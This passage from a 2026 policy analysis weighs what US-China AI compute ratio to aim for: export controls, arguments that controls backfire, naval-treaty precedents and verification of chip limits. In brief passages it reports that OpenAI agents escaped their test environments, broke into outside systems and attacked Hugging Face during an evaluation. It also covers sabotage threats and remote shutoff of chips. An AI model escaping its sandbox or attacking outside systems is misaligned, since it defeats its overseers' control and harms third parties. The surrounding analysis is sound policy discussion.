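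Amodei has proposed slowing down in this way. His September essay was partly a response to an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make their models safer. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed laws that would require outside testing and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while the United States kept its export controls on China. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that he supports three of the bills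 Feith recommended: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Parrack calculates how much compute such precautions would take at a ratio of 9 to 1. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses 0.5 on research, China has 0.5 left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The United States could instead use twice as much compute as China on research, extend its lead, and put much of the remainder into safety and security.

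This supports keeping a large lead but doesn't require the largest possible. Parrack's calculation uses roughly the existing ratio, which Moolenaar's 10% cap would preserve, and Amodei also thinks the present lead is enough.

The two arguments also conflict. A country that slows its research gives up some of the compounding that was supposed to make its lead permanent, and Amodei's speed limits are meant to prevent the most extreme form of that compounding. If China accepted no such limit, it might make up for its shortage of chips by letting AI improve itself freely. A wider gap would make that harder, which is probably the best reason for someone worried about safety to want more than the present ratio, because nobody knows how much compute full self-improvement would need.

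A national ratio can also overstate any one company's margin. At a ratio of 9 to 1, an American company with a ninth of the country's compute would have only as much as a Chinese project that pooled all of China's. Parrack considers this possibility among the objections to his argument.

It is doubtful that American companies would spend a lead on safety. The United States already had several times China's compute in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. OpenAI paused its work and cancelled a release, losing weeks or months by Parrack's account, but only after the break-ins. There is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic would use a lead this way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay, and Amodei writes that the company has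 repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who supports the three bills, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

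A wider gap with China would make it easier for these companies to slow down, but somebody would still have to make them do it, because much of the pressure on them comes from each other. It does nothing, for example, to protect Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, another American company. Amodei accepts this, which is why his plan asks for common limits on all the leading companies, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Anthropic's June report went further, saying that a meaningful slowdown would require agreement among leading labs "in multiple countries", according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), similarly wants any American slowdown to come with Chinese restraint.

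### Knowing when to stop

Seeking the widest possible gap has one practical advantage over setting a cap. An official who refuses every licence for an advanced chip doesn't need to know how many chips either country has, so the disputed estimates of Chinese production matter much less.

Many of the decisions are harder than that, though. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued an Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to any foreign business they owned at least half of. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. Feith objects that this reopened an easy way around the controls, and he may be right, but someone who wants the widest possible gap still has to decide how much retaliation to accept in exchange for the rule. The administration should have kept it if the goal is to widen the gap whatever the consequences. Otherwise,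 officials need some idea of how much harm a wider gap would justify, and "widest possible" doesn't specify that.

The value of widening the gap probably falls as the gap grows. Parrack's figures are close to a square-root rule, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. If that rule held for larger gaps, doubling a company's advantage from 3.5 to 7 times its rival's compute would make its research about 2.6 times as fast instead of 1.9, a gain of about 40%. That gain might be worth a great deal if self-improvement were about to take off, but much less otherwise.

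Feith mostly avoids this problem by arguing that denial has few downsides. He says Beijing's drive for self-reliance began long before the recent controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without facing comparable controls. He also thinks America should care more about its share of the world market for AI than about its chip sales in China. If he is right on all of this, there is hardly any reason to stop. But if the controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking, a policy with no stopping point could narrow the gap.

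Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead is closer to something officials could aim at, but the company doesn't say how much compute would produce such a lead, and in its preferred scenario the lead keeps growing after America reaches that goal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how long it should last, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The last question is especially awkward for people who expect the lead to become permanent. If Beijing believes them, it has more reason to steal American models, or take greater risks with its own, before it loses the chance to catch up.

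## The case that limits backfire

Feith thinks that refusing to sell China chips does the United States little harm. Others think it does a great deal, partly by strengthening China's chip industry, which could eventually undo the American lead. The best known of them is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. David Sacks, the White House AI czar under President Trump, made a similar case inside the government, and he and Huang persuaded Trump to allow sales of the H200. Triolo makes a fuller case in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*. The policy Sullivan announced in 2022 was supposed to put strict controls on a few technologies, but Triolo argues that the controls have spread to whole supply chains without any clear gain in security.

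Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology. He added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This amounts to a very loose target for the compute ratio with China, since any ratio above 1 to 1 in America's favor would meet it.

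Triolo would bring back something like the sliding scale that Sullivan abandoned. He suggests that only Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, or the later Feynman chips should count as cutting edge. Under that definition, American companies could sell China the B300, a Blackwell chip.

Nvidia would profit from looser rules, and Huang's record is another reason for caution. He had long denied that Nvidia's best chips were being smuggled into China, but told the senators that he now believed it (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). At the same hearing, Senator Warren accused him of "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Triolo works on China and technology policy as a partner at the consultancy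 DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. But analysts who don't sell chips make parts of the same argument, so it doesn't depend on Huang's word.

### Controls and China's own chips

Nvidia told Congress that restricting American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market" in which to build scale, according to *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei. If Washington stops the sales, the company buys Huawei's chips instead, which gives Huawei more money to develop its next chip and more customers to find faults in the current one.

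Triolo thinks the same thing happens with chipmaking machines. Each Chinese factory that can't buy American tools becomes a "technology incubator" for Chinese toolmakers. The toolmakers can start with memory chips, which don't need the most advanced machines, and then apply what they learn to the processors used for AI.

There is evidence that China is shifting to domestic chips and chipmaking equipment. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told the House Select Committee on China that domestic companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has begun testing a Chinese-made lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. A laboratory in Shenzhen has also built a prototype of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, though Chan thinks commercial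 use is probably years away.

Feith and other defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. China founded its two largest contract chipmakers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Its 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness. A reply to Triolo published by the Asia Society says "America's technology siege is working as intended", arguing that Beijing already had its goal and that the controls made Chinese companies use worse products at a critical time. SMIC's most advanced process reportedly costs 40% to 50% more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and yields about a third as many working chips.

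Chan accepts that the Chinese programme is decades old but says American controls kicked it "into high gear", initially when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and again in 2022 and 2023.

The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the aims of their government. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out only in January 2024. Beijing had been asking for self-reliance for years by then, but China's leading AI companies had mostly kept buying from Nvidia.

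### What China would have had without controls

The rise in domestic market share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ban on imports raises that share even if local factories make no more chips. Suppose Chinese companies buy 1 million foreign chips and 100,000 domestic ones, giving domestic chips 9% of the market. If foreign sales fall to 144,000 and domestic output stays the same, the domestic share rises to 41%.

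Output has grown too, but not all of it reflects progress in Chinese manufacturing. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that, after the controls began, TSMC made more than 2 million of the main silicon dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to Huawei's shell companies. A count of Huawei's chips from those years therefore includes silicon made in Taiwan.

On chip quality, however, Blablová and Rahman list specifications that imply Huawei has lost ground to Nvidia since 2020, even though they say Chinese hardware has been closing the gap, from about a tenth of the speed of Western chips in 2018 to about a third in 2025. Huawei's best chip in 2020 performed 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 82% of the speed of Nvidia's best. The figure fell to 38% in 2022 and 33% in 2024. Nvidia's rapid progress explains part of the fall, but Huawei also lost access to TSMC in 2020.

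Another Chinese company, Biren, designed the BR100, which was allegedly the fastest chip on the market when it came out in 2022. Biren depended on TSMC to make it, and export restrictions kept the chip from reaching customers. Without controls, then, China might now have better chips of its own design, made in Taiwan.

Refusing to sell China finished chips gives Huawei more customers, but blocking sales of chipmaking machines, or stopping TSMC from making Chinese designs, limits how many chips Huawei can supply. Washington did all of these within a few years, so it is hard to say what any one of them achieved. If it had done none of them, China would probably have much more compute today, most of it from Nvidia, but weaker chip factories and toolmakers.

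Chan and the Asia Society reply both rely heavily on the order of events, which can't show how much the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. A better test would compare Chinese factories that lost access to American machines with similar factories that could still buy them. If both groups switched to Chinese tools at about the same rate, pressure from Beijing would be the more likely cause. If the restricted factories switched much faster, that would be good evidence for Triolo's argument about incubators. Analysts could also check whether Chinese companies advanced faster in the products Washington restricted than in those it left alone, after accounting for how fast each set of products was already improving.

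Such comparisons have become harder to make. Triolo points out that the controls forced American companies to withdraw staff from Chinese factories, so the industry now knows less about what those factories can do. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to cap China's compute.

Chan concludes that controls have slowed China's AI in the near term and may speed up its chipmaking over the medium and long term. If so, much depends on when the second effect outweighs the first. In an invented example, Chinese factories make 200,000 B300 equivalents in the first year. Their output then grows by 30% a year if American companies sell China another 500,000 every year, and by either 40% or 60% if they sell nothing. The table shows the total compute China has added since the start, in millions of B300 equivalents.

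| End of year | American sales, output grows 30% | No sales, output grows 40% | No sales, output grows 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 36.3 |

If the ban raises growth to 60%, China has more compute from the seventh year on than it would have had without the ban. If growth rises only to 40%, this doesn't happen until the tenth year. If restrictions on machines keep growth at 30% despite the extra demand, China never makes up for the missing American chips. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself by 2028 may gladly accept a drawback in the 2030s, but the backfire argument is much more worrying for someone who expects a long competition.

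### Dependence and Beijing's limits on buying

Huang and Sacks also wanted to sell China less advanced chips so that its developers would stay "addicted" to American technology, as Triolo reports. The dependence comes largely from software. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has improved for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers often complain that it crashes and is poorly documented. Huawei has had to send engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to help them move their code. Huang says that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. If they worked mainly with CANN, they would help fix it, and other countries might then find Huawei's chips easier to adopt.

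In 2025, Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. ByteDance and Tencent planned to train models on their Nvidia chips and use Huawei's to run the finished models. Huawei has since made switching easier with its new Ascend 950PR, which according to Chan is more compatible with CUDA.

But dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and a customer who fears a cutoff has a reason to look for another supplier. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze Chinese companies' orders for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export controls, and in July it said it would let sales resume. Even if sales resumed, those companies would still know that Washington could stop them again the next year.

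Talk of addiction also seems to have made Beijing less willing to let Chinese companies buy American chips. Triolo writes that Beijing reacted badly and probably told companies privately not to buy the H20. By January 2026 it was holding back purchases of the H200 too, although Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of them. Triolo noted that Washington's conditions were another obstacle because Beijing would probably not let its companies reveal their customers to the US government. He reported that Washington had approved no H200 exports by late February.

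So Beijing was protecting Huawei's home market when Washington had agreed in principle to sell. This weakens Huang's argument, because lifting American limits would not by itself bring Chinese customers back to Nvidia. Beijing's later tolerance of some H200 purchases suggests that it will accept American chips where Huawei can't meet demand. Sales on those terms would add to China's compute without taking much business from Huawei. According to the Asia Society reply, they could even help Huawei abroad, since Chinese AI companies with Nvidia chips would leave more Ascends for export.

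Huang still defends licensed chip sales to China as a way to preserve American influence, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He has less influence in Washington than he had a year ago. He resigned in November after reports about his private life and has since returned, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says "the status quo is not coming back" with him.

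### Lost sales and research budgets

American companies that can't sell to China earn less, and Triolo argues that they will then spend less on research. He cites an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls impose "significant costs on domestic firms" that make the controlled technologies. He also cites a CSIS study from later that year, which warned that the controls could reduce American companies' market share and speed up China's relative progress. Huang warned Trump in 2025 that Nvidia stood to lose $5.5 billion from the restrictions on the H20.

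A loss of that size is unlikely to hold back Nvidia's research. Four of its largest potential customers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned to invest a combined $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) put Nvidia's value at roughly $4 trillion and described a "swelling cash pile" that the company was investing in cloud companies, suppliers and AI laboratories. The industry was also short of high-bandwidth memory, so Nvidia could probably have found other buyers for many of the chips it would have made for China. Still, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) calls the Chinese market "massively lucrative" and says that Huang found it nearly impossible to give up.

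American makers of chipmaking machines, such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, have more to lose. Triolo calls access to China "imperative" for keeping them viable, and says that Chinese toolmakers now compete with them in other countries too. The revenue argument is therefore strongest for the sales that Feith most wants to stop for security reasons.

Triolo adds that controls could reduce America's own compute. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and need American permission to bring in better machines. Limits on those factories and on Chinese memory makers have held down the supply of chips that AI companies are already competing for. The shortage also raises costs for Chinese buyers, so its effect on the compute ratio is unclear.

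### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories have become very good at saving compute, and Chan thinks they did so "largely out of necessity". He describes several methods:

- In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the weights work on each piece of text. If a model has 500 billion weights and uses 25 billion at a time, it needs roughly a twentieth of the computing per word that it would need if it used them all.
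- An ordinary model compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's sparse attention makes only a selection of these comparisons.
- Quantization stores the weights less precisely. Using 4 bits for each weight instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, though very low precision can make a model worse.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from DeepSeek's success that Chinese companies are adapting to the limits on hardware "rather than being inhibited by them". On this view, controls have taught China's engineers skills they will still have when they get more chips. Chatham House accepts, however, that the controls limit how much compute Chinese companies have.

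American companies can use the same skills. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and Chan notes that American laboratories and chipmakers are working on low-precision formats too. Suppose the ratio is 10 to 1 and Chinese engineers find a way to get twice as much work from each chip. The ratio is effectively 5 to 1 until American engineers copy the method. Then it is 10 to 1 again, and both countries can do twice as much as before. China gains a lasting advantage only from methods that Americans can't copy or that don't help a company with plenty of chips.

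Besides efficiency, Chan credits smuggled chips, compute rented abroad and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) with helping Chinese models stay close. He thinks distillation matters but that it can't explain everything, because American researchers recognize genuine innovations in the Chinese laboratories' published work.

Chinese companies are still short of compute. Zhipu had so many customers for its coding product that it cut daily new sign-ups to 20% of their earlier number, according to the Asia Society reply, and DeepSeek's service regularly slows down or fails. The reply argues that this shortage matters more than whether China can train a good model, because a company needs many chips to serve users around the world. Scarcity has probably made Chinese engineers more inventive, but their inventiveness hasn't made up for the missing chips.

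### Retaliation

China mines and processes most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, electronics and missiles. On 4 April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets. It widened the licensing system on 9 October and then suspended the additions. Triolo calls the system a response to American chip controls and expects it to constrain American policy towards China for a decade. He doubts that Beijing will ever license magnets for American military use, and thinks new sources of supply will take Washington many years and hundreds of billions of dollars.

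Chip controls were not the only possible cause. Beijing announced the April licences two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and Triolo himself says that China had been preparing the system since 2022. The October expansion is better evidence for his argument because it came less than two weeks after the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Washington soon shelved that rule, so retaliation seems to have worked in this case.

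The episode shows that a very broad control can provoke more retaliation than Washington is willing to accept. It's much weaker evidence that selling chips would make America safe from retaliation. Beijing would still dominate rare earths and could restrict them over tariffs or any other dispute. Ending chip controls would remove one reason to do so, but it would also give China more compute.

Beijing objects to the controls as unfair and harmful to trade. On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", the state news agency Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said the United States was stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries, and promised "necessary steps" in response.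 The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders. It asked for talks and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement named a specific countermeasure.

Chinese state media also say that controls will fail. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) warned that new curbs could speed up China's development of its own alternatives. Beijing, like Nvidia, has an interest in Americans believing this. Its demand for an end to the controls is compatible with the warning, because controls can hurt Alibaba and DeepSeek this year and still leave Huawei stronger in ten years.

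## The case for ratios agreed by both sides

Washington could cap China's compute, widen the gap or sell chips freely without Beijing's agreement. It could also negotiate a ratio with Beijing. The ratio might be the same either way. American officials could hold China to a tenth of American compute by refusing licences, or Beijing could promise to stay at a tenth in return for something it wanted. But Beijing has no reason to help enforce a limit that Washington sets by itself, and it benefits if Chinese companies smuggle in more chips or make more at home. If Beijing had agreed to the limit and gained from the deal, it could lose the deal because of those extra chips.

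The argument for agreement rests partly on the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself to feel safe, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both may end up worse off. American officials may want a 10 to 1 lead only so that they never fall behind in military AI. Chinese officials can't be sure of that, so they have reason to evade a limit imposed on them, race to build their own chips or sabotage American data centres. An agreement could let each side inspect the other, which an imposed limit can't do.

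Some people who want the United States to slow its AI research also want a deal with China. AEI's Hal Brands wants matching Chinese restraint, and Fortune (2026) reports that some experts suggest something like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would instead have the United States slow down first, and argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. If so, a deal could come later.

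### The Washington Treaty

Governments have agreed on arms ratios before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries stop building them for ten years and scrap nearly 1.9 million tons of warships. The treaty of February 1922 set eventual totals for battleships and battlecruisers of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese totals were in the ratio 5:5:3. New ships could displace no more than 35,000 tons, and navies generally could not replace a ship until it was 20 years old.

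The negotiators first had to agree on how to measure tonnage. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans and would otherwise have had to give up guns or armour to carry it. The choice of a unit for measuring chips could favour one side in the same way.

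Japan wanted a fleet with 70% of American tonnage. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's (1 ÷ 0.7), too small to attack with confidence. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough. The assumption may have been crude, but it gave Japan a reason to insist on 70% instead of 60%. Nobody has offered a comparable reason for capping China's compute at 10% rather than 15%.

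Japan settled for 60% after the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong bases near Japan, they would find it harder to use their larger fleets against it. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes also knew that Japan would accept 60% if he held out. He had listed the battleship *Mutsu* for scrapping as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete. Japan kept the ship, and the Americans and British got extra new ships in compensation.

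The treaty set no total for cruisers, which are smaller warships. It limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the navies promptly began building cruisers up to that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about which kinds of cruiser to limit. The London treaty of 1930 finally set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Japan got a different share of each:

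| Type of ship | Treaty | US limit (tons) | Japanese limit (tons) | Japan's share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 1922 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

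The ratio divided the Japanese navy. The Treaty Faction thought it protected Japan, since America had a much larger economy and could easily outbuild Japan in an open race. The Fleet Faction, led by Admiral Katō Kanji, regarded 60% as a humiliation and wanted parity. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, months after his government had signed the London treaty, and he died the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty, which expired two years later. It walked out of new talks in January 1936 when the other powers refused it parity.

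The treaty stopped the race in battleships for more than a decade. Some Japanese leaders preferred a known disadvantage to a race they would lose, and the treaty lasted as long as they could win that argument at home.

### Britain and Germany in 1935

Britain made a simpler bargain with Hitler's government in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935, which set a permanent limit on the German fleet of 35% of total British tonnage. The limit for submarines was 45% of British submarine tonnage, though Germany could claim the right to build up to 100%.

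Germany's limit rose whenever Britain's fleet grew, as a cap on China's compute would rise with America's. But Germany was so far below 35% in 1935 that the agreement mostly gave it permission to rearm. The Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having submarines and allowed it only a few small warships. German shipyards could now work at full speed for years without reaching the limit. In early 1939 Hitler ordered a much larger fleet, with ten battleships and four aircraft carriers, and in April he renounced the agreement.

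Germany also cheated on the size of its ships. It declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the ship's standard displacement was more than 41,000. Neither this agreement nor the Washington Treaty let foreign inspectors board a ship and check.

A ceiling far above what the weaker side can build is easy to agree on but restrains very little. A 10% cap on Chinese compute would force Beijing to stop or slow its growth from the first day, because China is already at about that level. Beijing would therefore want much more in return than Hitler did.

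### From ships to chips

The shift to cruisers is probably the most useful precedent for AI, since a limit on one kind of hardware encourages investment in others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. If those could do some of the same work, a treaty that ignored them would encourage countries to invest in them instead. Countries could also compete in software and talent, which a count of chips doesn't measure.

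Other parts of the precedent apply poorly to AI chips. A 35,000-ton battleship used up a ninth of Japan's allowance and took several years to build at one of a few known shipyards. Foreign governments could misjudge its exact size, but they were very unlikely to overlook the ship itself. AI chips are harder to track, because a lorry can carry hundreds of them and buyers resell them or rent them out across borders. The factories are easier to watch, because only a few in the world make the most advanced chips. Inspectors there could count new chips before they left, but not the ones already in use.

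Chips also become outdated much faster than warships. A navy could accept the same tonnage limit for 14 years because its ships lasted 20. American compute has been roughly tripling every year, so a total fixed at today's level would be about a third of what American companies would otherwise have in a year, and a ninth in two years. An agreement would have to either halt most construction in both countries or let the totals grow and fix only the ratio, as Britain and Germany did.

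The biggest difference between limiting battleships and limiting AI chips may be financial. Battleships cost taxpayers a lot and earned nothing, so every government at the Washington conference had a reason to stop building them. AI chips earn revenue and serve civilian customers, so a treaty that held back construction would cost companies a great deal while saving their governments little.

### The threat of sabotage

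The naval powers had no easy way to sink each other's ships in peacetime. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that AI projects are easier to sabotage. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

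If they are right, a wider compute gap could be dangerous for the leading country. The closer the United States came to a decisive lead, the more China would have to gain by attacking. But sabotage is a poor way for China to narrow the gap if the United States retaliates. Suppose the United States has 10 million B300 equivalents, China has 1 million, and each destroys 500,000 of the other's. The ratio rises from 10:1 to 19:1. China would benefit only if it hit something much more valuable than the average data centre, such as a project about to achieve full recursive self-improvement, and if the American retaliation did less damage.

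A government threatening to sabotage its rival's AI project would also have to know when to strike. Radar can detect a missile launch, but AI research advances gradually and mostly in private, with no obvious moment when a normal lead becomes a bid for dominance. A cyberattack might delay a project by only weeks, and copies of the model could survive elsewhere. Bombing data centres in Virginia would start a war, so Washington might not believe the threat. Still, neither government can rule out an attack, and that uncertainty may be enough to make a bargain attractive.

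*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a story about such a bargain. An American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues. To avoid war, the United States accepts an agreement that lets China check that American AI is advancing slowly. Most of the monitoring applies to the United States, because China has too little compute to need much monitoring. The agreement might also give China older American models or a share of the economic gains.

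The agreement in the story limits the speed of American development but doesn't set a ratio. It does suggest that the country with more compute might have to accept more inspection, which is the opposite of current policy.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal would deliberately make both countries' compute easy to destroy. The project calls the threat that enforces it "mutually assured compute destruction", which Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes as a version of MAIM. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. Each side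 needs a way to shut off the other's chips quickly because this compute, the "dry tinder", could set off very fast AI progress if the deal broke down.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks a crisis could be worse if each side can destroy the other's data centres at will. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side's weapons can survive a first strike and hit back. The data centres would not survive one, so during a false alarm each government might attack or seize the other's chips before losing its own.

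### Checking an agreed limit

An agreement can limit how much compute a country has or what the country does with it. A ratio limits only the amount, which makes inspection easier because an inspector can count chips without seeing the models running on them. But this also makes a ratio a weak safety measure, because both countries could train dangerous models as fast as they liked while staying at 10 to 1. Most published proposals for verified limits come from people worried about safety, and those proposals limit how compute is used.

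*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An executive council run by the United States and China would oversee the system and could add other members. Participating governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them at known sites, track new ones and watch how companies use them. The limit on training runs is a fixed number, so it is the same for a country with 10 million chips as for one with 1 million.

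The banned amount, 10²⁴ operations, is small by current standards. A thousand H100s averaging 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers would reach it in about two weeks, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every large group of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reflects this by defining a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible. It examines only whether tracking and inspections are technically feasible, not whether governments or companies would tolerate them.

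Plan A's supporters think governments could account for nearly all AI compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, write that about 99% of it sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors at these sites and in chip factories would let each government confirm that it could check at least 98.5% of the other's chips.

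Whether 98.5% is enough depends on what the agreement limits. If China had 1 million B300 equivalents and hid 1.5% of them, it would have 15,000 secret chips. These would hardly affect a 10 to 1 ratio, but even if they were no faster than H100s, they could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about a day. If the United States hid the same share of its 10 million, it would have 150,000 secret chips, equal to 15% of China's stock. China would have good reason to demand stricter inspection of American chips than it allowed of its own.

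The starting count might be even harder. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Beijing would have to either declare them, which would help American investigators trace the smugglers, or begin the agreement with a false declaration. An amnesty would help, but Washington would have to forgive smuggling it was prosecuting.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a verified slowdown is already technically possible and that only political will is missing. It argues that China would have strong reasons to join if the United States slowed down first and offered mutual audits. It also presents sceptics' objections that countries would refuse monitoring that might leak trade secrets, that methods for protecting those secrets aren't yet robust, and that a government in physical control of the chips could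 try to tamper with the monitors. Friedman adds that Plan A's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or behind schedule. Counting chips for a ratio would avoid some of these difficulties, though the parties would still have to trust the inspectors and each other's declarations.

Trust is scarce for other reasons. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) recalled the optimism around a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, when Americans hoped China might give up hacking for commercial gain, and said he hears less of that optimism now.

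The AI Futures Project has since proposed a less demanding rule for American companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company disclose how it divides its compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts research on more capable models from 64% of its compute to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI progress by a year. Two countries could adopt such a rule without agreeing on a ratio or giving up any chips.

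### Why China might accept less

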